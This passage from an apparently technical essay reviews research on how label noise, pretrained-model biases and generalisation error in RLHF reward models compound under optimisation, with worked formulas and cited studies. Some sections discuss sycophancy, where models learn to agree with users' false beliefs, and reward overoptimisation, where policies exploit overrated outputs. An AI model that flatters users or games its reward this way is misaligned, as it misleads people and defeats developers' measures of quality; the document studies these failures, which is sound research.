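An appendix reports the same reversal for noisy preferences. A simulated labeller sometimes chose the worse trajectory, and mistakes were more likely when the two were close. Where the team counted the mistakes, they affected just under 3% of pairs. In the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the truth on the training data than the one learned from clean labels (0.136 against 0.165) but further from it under optimisation (0.164 against 0.130). The noise also increased the divergence between training and optimised behaviour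 from 4.7 to 13.2. These are averages over a few runs, and in the reaching task with the large dataset the divergence fell slightly. But the results suggest that the effect of a small amount of random label error can go unnoticed on familiar data and show up only where the reward model has to extrapolate.

### The pretrained base decides what the labels don't

The robots' reward models started from random parameters, but a language reward model starts from a pretrained model that already contains many associations between words and ideas. If the labels don't determine the scores of some outputs, these associations may well do so.

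In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical preference data with identical settings. They then had the models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The two language models' word probabilities differed in the same way before any preference training.

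Both reward models were trained on the same labels, so they should have been estimating the same label reward h. Where they disagree about which answer is better, at least one must be wrong about h, and the labels can't be the reason. In a run on about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Across datasets of different sizes, closing the gap between Llama and Gemma on this dimension took roughly 100,000 pairs, and with Qwen, a model from Alibaba, a gap remained even then. Preference datasets contain few one-word answers, so these answers are useful for detecting the base model's influence but don't reliably show how large it is in ordinary answers.

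The choice of base model also affects accuracy on ordinary comparisons. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 language models on the same preference data. Replacing the usual Llama base with the best model of similar size raised scores on RewardBench, a standard test of about 3,000 pairs, by 3% to 14%.

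Even the random seed used in pretraining can affect which outputs a reward model scores highest. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the same architecture five times with different seeds, then trained reward models from each on the same human preferences. Models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. On a summarisation task, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs chose different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time. Some of those disagreements must have been between drafts of nearly equal quality. But reward models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen outputs markedly lower than the model that chose them, which is one reason developers combine several reward models into an ensemble.

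Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), however, conclude in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* that reward models' bias for or against certain opening phrases comes largely from the dataset. They put phrases such as "I am a woman." in front of otherwise identical answers. Before preference training, the base models had different biases, with one favouring "white" over "hispanic" and another the reverse. Their biases became similar after they were trained on answers from Reddit forums, with upvotes as the labels. One reward model preferred an answer with "I am a woman." to the same answer without it in 98.8% of cases. Reward models trained on Anthropic's machine-written dialogues instead preferred answers with no such phrase.

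I think the two findings are compatible if the base model matters most where the data contain little relevant signal. The Reddit datasets were smaller than those on which Llama and Gemma still differed, so the amount of data can't explain the convergence. Something in the Reddit answers probably biased every base model in the same direction. Nobody asked the Reddit voters whether they would prefer an answer with the added phrase, so it is unclear whether the shared bias correctly predicts their preferences or is a shared mistake.

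### Is a gold model a fair substitute for people?

A gold reward model is itself a neural network and could be easier to imitate than people are. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for both their gold model and their proxies, and they warn that correlation between reward models might keep their results from transferring to real settings. Eisenstein and colleagues found that when reward models come from the same pretraining run, each overrates the outputs that the others score highest. If something similar holds within a family of models, a gold model will fail to penalise some mistakes that people would notice, and the experiment will understate the problem.

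The gold model could also be harder to imitate. It preferred the pothole answer over "A sponge", which few people would, so a proxy that gets the riddle right is marked wrong for not sharing that preference. Once the policy writes text unlike the gold model's training data, the gold score may fall for reasons unrelated to quality.

We therefore can't infer much from the exact position of the peak about how far one can safely optimise against a reward model trained on human feedback. The evidence that the failure exists is stronger. The true reward in the reaching task is a simple formula that penalises distance to the target and effort. It has none of a neural network's quirks, and the learned reward still failed. But those reward models were tiny and had no pretraining, so they don't show how often this failure occurs in language tasks. In the work of Stiennon and colleagues, people judged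 summaries to be worse after heavy optimisation, but the labels may have been wrong too. A closer test would use questions with checkable answers and train the reward model only on pairs that people had labelled correctly.

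## What do wrong labels do to a reward model on their own?

Random labelling mistakes weaken a reward model's training signal, which developers can offset by collecting more labels. If labellers share a mistake, the reward model learns it, and collecting more labels only makes the model learn it more precisely.

### Random flips

Suppose that attentive labellers would choose A over B with probability p, and that a slip then reverses each recorded choice with probability ε, whatever the pair. The record shows A as the winner if the labeller chose A and did not slip, or chose B and did:

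p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.25, p′ is 0.70, so the better answer is still preferred most of the time. This holds for every pair as long as ε is below 1/2. At 1/2 the labels are random, and above 1/2 the worse answer is preferred more often.

The wrong labels preserve the order of the responses but shrink the differences between their rewards. In Bradley-Terry terms, A's lead falls from 2.2 to 0.85. A very small lead is multiplied by about 1 − 2ε, which here halves it, and no lead can exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), here 1.1, even when one response is obviously better. Best-of-n sampling works as before because it depends only on the order, but under a KL penalty the smaller differences move the policy less, much as a larger β would.

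Collecting a thousand labels on this pair would average out the scatter around 70%, but would not bring the rate back to 90%. So if the slips are part of the labelling process, the label reward h is compressed, and strictly speaking the compression belongs to h − r*.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give a loss that undoes the compression if the flip rate is known. They derived it for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model, but it also works for reward models. If L is the usual loss on the recorded label and L′ the loss on the opposite label, the corrected loss is

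[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the label flips, this equals the loss from the unflipped label. In practice nobody knows ε, so the authors propose tuning it by cross-validation.

### The cost in labels

Flips also make it harder to find out which answer is ahead. Take a close pair with p = 0.5 + δ. After the flips, the expected share of labels for A is 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)δ. With m labels, the observed share scatters around this value with a standard error of about 0.5/√m, so A's lead, measured in standard errors, is

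2(1 − 2ε)δ√m

To keep this number constant, m must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 4 when ε = 0.25. If p = 0.55, a lead of two standard errors then requires 1,600 noisy labels instead of 400 clean ones. A reward model pools evidence from many similar pairs, so the same arithmetic applies even though no single pair is labelled 400 times.

The number of labels needed rises slowly at first and then steeply, by a factor of 1.6 at 10% flips, 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. For clear pairs the factor is larger, about 9 for p = 0.9 and ε = 0.25, but these pairs need few labels to begin with. Chowdhury and colleagues reach the same factor by proving, for a simplified class of policies, that the estimation error of their corrected method is at most of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. The correction therefore removes the compression,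 but it still requires the extra labels.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* includes a run in which noise changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The scaling trend from the noiseless runs still held, with a slightly looser fit, though the paper's theory predicts this trend under noise only if there are more comparisons.

### How accuracy responds to injected flips

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested the effect of wrong labels using four public preference datasets and four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs and measured accuracy on evaluation pairs. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. Shen and colleagues describe performance as unaffected when fewer than 30–40% of labels are flipped,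 both on the evaluation pairs and on RewardBench.

However, percentages of peak accuracy can make a noisy model look better than it is. If the peak were 70%, a model that guessed would still reach 71% of it, because guessing is right half the time. The lowest figure, 78.9%, came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and may be closer to guessing than it looks.

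SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, tolerated flipped labels better than HH-RLHF in three of the four models, even though HH-RLHF is very redundant. Training on 10–25% of HH-RLHF was enough for over 95% of the final accuracy, whereas SafeRLHF needed at least half. One might expect redundancy to help, because a dataset with 30% of its labels flipped is worth only about a sixth of its size in clean labels. But HH-RLHF probably had more wrong labels to begin with, as Shen and colleagues suspect, because its predicted probabilities fell towards 50% faster as they added flips. Added flips do more damage when some labels are already wrong. If 20% are wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random brings the total to 38%, and the dataset must then be about 17 times as large as a clean one to be worth the same, rather than 6 times.

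In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the HelpSteer2 dataset, using labels with seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Before training, they replaced some of the labels with a random level. A random level carries no information about which answer is better, so replacing a share c of the labels weakens the overall signal about which answer is better as much as flipping a share c/2 of them.

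| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues describe performance at 25% as matching the clean baseline, which is true on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench. Performance falls most steeply after 75% on both benchmarks. This is broadly consistent with the earlier study when converted to equivalent flips, although a seven-level label also records the strength of the preference, which a flip rate doesn't capture.

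They also tested what they call systematic noise, moving labels one level up or down. RewardBench accuracy was still 84.6% when every label was moved. But each label was equally likely to move up or down, and a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. The result therefore shows that the model tolerates imprecise labels, but gives no evidence about errors that favour one kind of answer.

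Wrong labels also change a reward model's accuracy less than they change the scores used to compute it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. At 10% flips, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The chosen answer's average score lead over the rejected one halved at 16% flips in the smaller model and at 33% in the larger. The flip formula predicts that small leads will halve at 25% and large ones sooner, so the two measurements lie on either side of a reasonable estimate.

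Wu trained some models with 50% of the labels flipped, so the labels contained no information. The models' scores still correlated with answer length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels.

### When the noise depends on the example

Real labellers make more mistakes on some examples than on others. An answer that ignores an explicit instruction is easy to reject, but people will disagree about two reasonable answers with different strengths. Uneven noise can change the order of outputs even if every flip rate is below one half. Suppose people label answers as good or bad, and attentive labellers would call X good 80% of the time and Y good 70% of the time. If 35% of the labels for X and 5% of those for Y are flipped, the recorded rates are 59% for X and 68% for Y, and a reward model that fits them perfectly will wrongly prefer Y.

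Wu tested how much it matters which labels are wrong by reversing 30% of the labels in two ways. Reversing the labels of the pairs with the smallest difference in score nearly destroyed the training signal, while reversing those of the pairs with the largest difference left it mostly intact. The first result is more worrying because people are least reliable when labelling close pairs.

Asking labellers to explain their choices may not catch such errors. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared AI answers and then justified their choice, but on some trials the justification page showed the answer they had rejected instead. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 trials. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

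A single flip rate cannot correct this kind of noise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a flip probability for each pair and builds it into the training loss. In its tests, ordinary DPO was among the methods that deteriorated fastest as flips increased. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) exclude the most suspicious examples when matching predictions to labels. An automatic check in that paper flagged 1.4% of the labels in one public dataset and 47.8% in another, though a flagged label may be hard to predict rather than wrong.

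### CleanRM

The same group's later method, *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), keeps every example and corrects the loss on each. It uses single answers that people have marked good or bad, as with a "like" button, rather than pairs. Each answer x has two noise rates: μ(x), the chance that it gets a bad label if it is truly good, and ν(x), the chance that it gets a good label if it is truly bad.

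If ρ is the noise rate that applies to an answer, its expected loss in ordinary training is

loss on the true label + ρ × (loss on the wrong label − loss on the true label)

The second term can dominate once a model has begun to learn. Suppose a model gives a good answer a 95% chance of being good. Under the usual logistic loss, a correct label pushes the answer's score up with a gradient of size 0.05, and a wrong label pushes it down with a gradient of size 0.95. If only 10% of the labels are wrong, the average downward push is still about twice the upward one (0.095 against 0.045), and training lowers the prediction to 90%. If 60% are wrong, the prediction falls to 40%, and the model rates the good answer as more likely bad than good.

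The noisy labels alone generally do not reveal μ and ν, since an answer that people call good 60% of the time might be mediocre or might be excellent and often misjudged. CleanRM therefore needs a small set of clean labels, 5% of the training data in the main experiments. A small network guesses both rates for every answer, and the method uses the guesses to reconstruct the true label from the recorded one, r:

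(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, a recorded 1 becomes 1.5 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.17. Neither is a possible label, but for a truly good answer, which gets a 1 in 70% of cases, they average exactly 1. CleanRM adjusts the guessed rates until the reconstructed labels match the clean ones as closely as possible, comparing answers with similar meanings (the technique is called optimal transport). It then trains the reward model with a loss like that of Chowdhury and colleagues, but with separate rates for each answer and each direction. For a recorded "good" label the loss is

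[(1 − ν) × loss on "good" − μ × loss on "bad"] / (1 − μ − ν)

and for a recorded "bad" label the roles are exchanged. Pan and colleagues prove that this equals the clean loss on average if the rates are correct and μ + ν is below 1.

To test the method, they took three datasets, treated the existing ratings as correct, and flipped labels at rates that depended on the answer. The table gives R² on clean test data. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

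| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Best earlier method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

On HelpSteer, a version of CleanRM with one flip rate for all answers reached only 0.100, so nearly half of the gain over ordinary training comes from estimating the rates separately. CleanRM's lead over earlier methods is smaller than its lead over ordinary training, and two of those methods had lower mean absolute error on all three datasets. The noise was simulated. In real use, the estimated rates will be least reliable for kinds of answer that the clean set hardly covers, so a method for correcting label error can itself generalise poorly.

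CleanRM can correct some systematic label error as well as random slips. If labellers call 70% of a certain kind of good answer bad, and rarely make the opposite mistake, then μ is 0.7 and ν might be 0.1, which the formula allows. This error is systematic because the majority is wrong. But the correction works only if whoever supplied the clean labels does not share the mistake.

### Sycophancy: what labellers prefer

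Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, is the best-studied candidate for a mistake that labellers share. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the labellers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

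Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted from unwarranted agreement by having an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
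|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of labellers' preference for agreement comes from cases where agreeing is right. Where agreeing is wrong, the preference varies between datasets, so labellers don't have a general taste for flattery. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to capture diverse values. The same flattering answer could well get a higher label reward under Chatbot Arena's procedure than under Community Alignment's.

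The figures for valid claims suggest that a reward model could also learn sycophancy from correct labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that if most users in a dataset are right, labellers will correctly prefer answers that agree with them, and the model may learn to reward agreement itself. This would be purely generalisation error, although the resulting behaviour would look just like that caused by biased labels.

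### Sycophancy: what the reward model prefers

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, which was trained partly on the data they analysed. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction in 95% of cases. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time.

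The team also asked crowdworkers without internet access to compare the explained corrections with the agreeing replies, using five crowdworkers for each pair. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. This is some evidence of systematic label error. The error may have little to do with flattery, because these crowdworkers were not the users who held the false beliefs. They sometimes could not tell a convincing falsehood from the truth without looking anything up.

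The 95% figure is harder to interpret. Nobody asked the crowdworkers about the bare corrections, which they too might have found unhelpfully short. Also, each agreeing reply was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 drafts. This selection may have favoured replies that reward models overrate and people do not.

### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens if labellers do lean towards agreement. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they pair every agreeing answer with every correcting one and average the log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model fits and data are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. When it is positive, light optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic.

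The average log-odds for the agreeing answer can be negative even when that answer is favoured in most pairs. Suppose it wins 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and loses 95% of the time in the tenth. The log-odds are about 0.2 in each of the nine and −2.9 in the tenth, so the average is slightly negative, and light optimisation would reduce sycophancy. Under strong optimisation, rare answers with very high scores matter most and can make sycophancy increase instead.

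The effect can be large even if no labeller has a strong preference. Suppose labellers prefer agreement 60% of the time in every such pair, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, and the starting policy agrees with the false belief in 30% of its answers. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the best policy agrees in 39%. With β = 0.1, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58, and the best policy agrees in 96%. If the starting policy almost never agrees with the false belief, though, a modest gap has little agreement to amplify.

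Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment measured r̂ but not h, so it confirms that a reward tilted towards agreement changes the policy without establishing that labellers caused this bias.

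The proposed remedy lowers the reward for any answer that endorses a false belief, by just enough to stop optimisation from increasing sycophancy. If a developer can reliably detect such answers, this should work whether the bias towards sycophancy came from the labels or from generalisation, so its success would also be little evidence of which error was present.

### Why more labels of the same kind do not help

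If each labeller independently picks the better answer 60% of the time, the majority of 5 labellers is right in 68% of cases, the majority of 25 in 85%, and the majority of 101 in 98%. If a misconception leads each labeller to pick the worse answer 60% of the time on certain prompts, those percentages become the chances that the majority is wrong. With unlimited labels, the reward model scores the worse answer 0.41 higher on these prompts, which is the correct fit to the labels. The theory of Shapira and colleagues assumes unlimited data, so the amplification it describes cannot come from a shortage of labels.

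Correcting for random flips can strengthen a mistake that labelers share. If a developer sees a 60% preference for the false answer and assumes a flip rate of 25%, reversing the flip formula gives a preference of (0.60 − 0.25)/0.5, or 70%. The preference for the false answer rises because the developer has treated the shared mistake as a real preference weakened by noise.

A labelling process that makes different mistakes can help. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers could not look anything up. A developer would learn more about such misconceptions from a few hundred labels by people who can look things up than from many thousands by people who cannot. The developer could also use those few hundred labels as the clean set for a method such as CleanRM, provided they cover the kinds of question that the original labellers get wrong.

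## Why does optimisation compound the two errors?

Optimisation favours outputs with high scores, and either error can raise an output's score. Under a KL penalty, the effects of the two errors multiply, because the best policy weights outputs by e^(r̂/β). With β = 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1, a generalisation error of +0.3 makes an output 20 times as likely as it should be, relative to correctly scored outputs. A label error of +0.2 makes it 7.4 times as likely, and both errors together make it 148 times as likely.

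The total damage depends on how common such outputs are and how far the policy moves towards them.

### A bound on the damage

In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He prove an upper limit on the damage. They compare the objective the policy is trained on (average r̂ minus the KL penalty) with the objective the developers want (average r* minus the same penalty). The penalties cancel, so the gap is the average of the error e = r̂ − r* over the policy's outputs.

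The reward model learned from different outputs, however. Let w be the number of times likelier an output is under the policy than under the training distribution, from which the developers drew the outputs they had labelled. Averaging e over the policy's outputs gives the same result as averaging w·e over the training distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√(average of w²) × √(average of e²)

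with both averages taken over the training distribution. The first factor is the coverage coefficient, C. It equals √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the average of (w − 1)². If the policy's outputs have the same distribution as the training outputs, C is 1, and it grows as the policy's outputs become rarer among them. The second factor is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the kind of output it was trained on.

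The proof assumes that the policy never produces an output with zero probability in the training distribution, and that C is finite. Language models give almost any text some probability, so these assumptions often hold formally even though C is extremely large. The proof also assumes a finite mean-square error, which follows here because the paper restricts both rewards to between 0 and 1. Raw reward-model scores have no such limits, so a developer would have to rescale them to apply the result.

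C covers changes in the prompts as well as in the policy. Tang, Chen and He show that C is at most the product of a prompt coefficient and a policy coefficient. If programming questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts but 50% of the prompts in use, the prompt coefficient is 1.67 before any optimisation.

The second factor includes both label error and generalisation error, since e is their sum. If label error has a root-mean-square size of 0.03 and generalisation error 0.04, and the two are uncorrelated with averages of zero, their squares add and the total is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The total would be 0.07 if the two were perfectly correlated and 0.01 if they were perfectly negatively correlated. In the uncorrelated case, removing the label error lowers the total only to 0.04, because squaring gives the larger error more weight.

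Developers cannot normally measure this factor from preference labels, because measuring it requires comparing scores with r*. If they checked the reward model against many more labels from the same labellers, they would find 0.04 and miss the rest.

### What the bound gives for best-of-n

For best-of-n sampling, C has a simple formula if the labelled outputs came from the starting policy. Here w is the density n·u^(n−1) from the derivation of the KL formula, with u an output's rank from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Its square averages n²/(2n − 1), which gives

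C = n/√(2n − 1)

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result that gives this value as an upper limit.

C is 2.9 at n = 16 and 22.6 at n = 1,024. With a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the bound is 0.14 at n = 16 and 1.13 at n = 1,024. The second bound is uninformative because two rewards between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. The bound passes 1 at about 800 drafts, where the KL divergence is 5.7. In reinforcement learning, if the scores are normally distributed under the starting policy, the best KL-penalised policy has C = e^KL, so the bound reaches 1 sooner, at a KL divergence of 3.

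Two reward models with the same root-mean-square error can behave very differently under optimisation, so the bound does not predict the actual gap. Suppose one model scores every output 0.05 too high. The gap is 0.05 at any n, and best-of-n still picks the best output. Suppose the other scores 99.75% of outputs correctly but gives a perfect score of 1 to the remaining 0.25%, which deserve 0. Its root-mean-square error is also 0.05, but best-of-16 returns one of the worthless outputs 4% of the time, and best-of-1,024 returns one 92% of the time. The bound holds for both models, but a developer who knew only the root-mean-square error could not tell which one they had.

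### How much of a gain is real

For independent, normally distributed noise, the regressional formula used by Gao and colleagues gives an expected value instead of a limit. If X is the target reward and Z is the error, then on average the real share of any gain in score is Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Let X have variance 1, and let label error and generalisation error each have variance 0.5. If the two errors are independent, their sum Z has variance 1 and half of any gain is real. Removing either error raises that share to two thirds, and removing both raises it to 1. Removing the first error therefore adds one sixth and removing the second adds one third, whichever error is removed first. A modest benefit from better labelling therefore doesn't mean that label error was the smaller problem.

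These figures depend on the errors being independent. If label error and generalisation error were always equal, Z would have variance 2 and only a third of the gain would be real. If they always cancelled, the whole gain would be real, and removing one of them would lower the real share to two thirds.

It matters even more whether the errors are independent of quality. For jointly normal variables, the share in general is

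(Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2Cov(X, Z))

which can be negative. With Var(X) = 1, Var(Z) = 4 and a covariance of −1.5, it is −0.25, so every extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of target reward. This happens when the errors are large and mostly favour bad outputs, for example if the reward model likes padding and padded answers are worse.

Zero correlation is not enough to prevent trouble. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a target reward with a standard normal distribution and an error that affects only mediocre outputs, those between −1 and 1. For these outputs the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other scores are exactly right. The average error is therefore zero at every level of quality. Yet about one output in 190 reaches a score of 5 through a lucky error, while one in 3.5 million deserves it. Raising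 the required score further never selects the excellent outputs. (The paper gives the limiting average quality as 0. With these distributions it should be 1, the top of the mediocre range, but the point is the same.)

### Errors among the highest scores

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the bound with an exact identity. It applies to the policy that best trades off r̂ against the KL penalty. Let w now be the number of times likelier this policy makes an output than the starting policy does, which is e^(r̂/β) divided by its average. For any reward r′, the policy's gain over the starting policy is

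Cov(r′, w)

where the covariance is over the starting policy's outputs. The proof is short. The new average of r′ is the old average of w·r′, and w averages 1, so subtracting the old average of r′ leaves the covariance.

Setting r′ to r* gives the real gain, and setting it to r̂ − r* gives the unreal part of the gain in score. Covariance is linear, so the unreal part divides exactly into one term for label error and one for generalisation error. In both terms, each error is weighted in proportion to w. With β = 0.1, an output scored 0.9 has 55 times the weight of one scored 0.5, so errors among the highest-scored outputs matter most.

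Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 equally likely outputs. It correctly gives 990 of them 0.5 and gives the other ten 0.9. Two of those ten should have scored 0.9, and the other eight should have scored 0.3.

| Policy | Share of outputs from the top ten | Average score | Average target reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 0.1 | 36% | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| β = 0.05 | 97% | 0.89 | 0.42 |

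The root-mean-square error over all 1,000 outputs is only 0.054. If labellers would also have overrated five of the eight bad outputs by the same amount, label error accounts for five eighths of the unreal gain and generalisation error for the rest. If the reward model had instead underrated eight good outputs by 0.6, the policy would have produced them less often, and the average would have changed little.

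Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compare a policy optimised against the learned reward with one optimised against the true reward. The error enters the difference through e^((r̂ − r*)/β), and they conclude that the loss grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. But if the error is independent of the target reward, the weight splits into a factor for each, and the error doesn't change how much target reward the policy gains at a given β, only how far the policy moves to get it. In the earlier example with normal distributions, at β = 1, the two errors together raise the KL divergence from 0.5 to 1, while the gain in target reward stays at 1.

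The identity describes an optimum that training may not reach. In the paper's experiments on summarisation and safety, policies trained with PPO, GRPO or DPO gained substantially less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence, though best-of-n came close. The experiments measured the reward being optimised and did not test the results about mistaken rewards.

A developer with trustworthy judgements of a sample of the starting policy's outputs could use the identity to predict the real gain before training. Estimates of the gain in r̂ usually settled within a thousand outputs per prompt, but they converged more slowly under weak penalties, because a few very high scores then dominate the covariance and a modest sample may not contain them.

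### When a few scores are enormous

If reward scores are unbounded, a KL penalty may not limit the damage at all. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

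To construct such a policy, choose a threshold t and raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t. These outputs then contribute at least c to the average score. If p is their original probability, the KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log((c/t)/p)

With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. For example, let p = 1/t³ and c = 10. The divergence is 0.15 at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. With an exponential tail, p = e^−t, it would be about 10 at both values of t.

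If the target reward is not heavy-tailed, a policy this close to the starting policy must have almost the same average target reward. The policy can then get an enormous score with almost no real gain. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the target reward, and the target reward has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the average target reward grow without limit.

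A reward-model score as extreme as 1,000 would almost certainly be generalisation error. If labellers choose the wrong output even 1% of the time, the label rewards of two outputs can differ by at most log(99), or about 4.6, so a score of 1,000 cannot accurately predict their choices.

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the score and the KL divergence would grow. They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but harder to classify on random tokens. A search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of about 0.33. That string was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would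 produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only 0.02.

If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails cannot explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues infer that the errors there depended on quality, meaning that whatever the policies exploited also made the outputs worse. This agrees with the explanation Gao and colleagues reached by elimination. However, OpenAI's reward models may still have had heavy tails, and nobody outside the company could test them.

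The coverage coefficient reveals a danger that the KL divergence does not. In the example with p = 1/t³, C rises from about 316 at t = 1,000 to 10,000 at t = 1,000,000, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that give more weight to large probability ratios and whose order-2 version is log C². They prove that limiting a Rényi divergence keeps the average score finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, though not for tails as heavy as 1/t³. A finite average score does not guarantee that any of the gain is real.

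With a penalty of order 2, the best policy multiplies an output's probability by an amount proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, instead of by an exponential of the score. Above the threshold, the effects of label error and generalisation error therefore add instead of multiplying.

### How overrated features crowd the next dataset

Developers often collect new labels on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. This lowers C in the coverage bound, because the training distribution moves towards the policy. It also changes the second factor, which now averages the error over the new outputs and rises if labellers misjudge them.

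The reward model's earlier mistakes also affect which outputs the labellers see. Casper and colleagues warn that overrated features become more common in later feedback data while underrated ones disappear. Feedback can hardly correct the mistake once the policy has stopped producing alternatives.

Suppose 5% of the starting policy's answers are blunt, and blunt answers are as good as the others but score 0.3 lower. Among 10,000 random pairs, about 950 compare a blunt answer with one that isn't blunt, and only these pairs give information about bluntness. After optimisation with β = 0.1, only 0.26% of answers are blunt, and 10,000 new pairs contain about 52 such comparisons. If those comparisons don't correct the score and the developers optimise again from the new policy, the next 10,000 pairs contain about 3.

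New labels can more easily correct a reward model that overrates a feature if the labellers judge the feature correctly and the policy still produces some outputs without it for comparison. If the labellers overrate the feature too, each round adds examples in which they approve of it. As the dataset grows, the reward model makes the same mistake with higher confidence.

### How wrong labels in one domain spread to others

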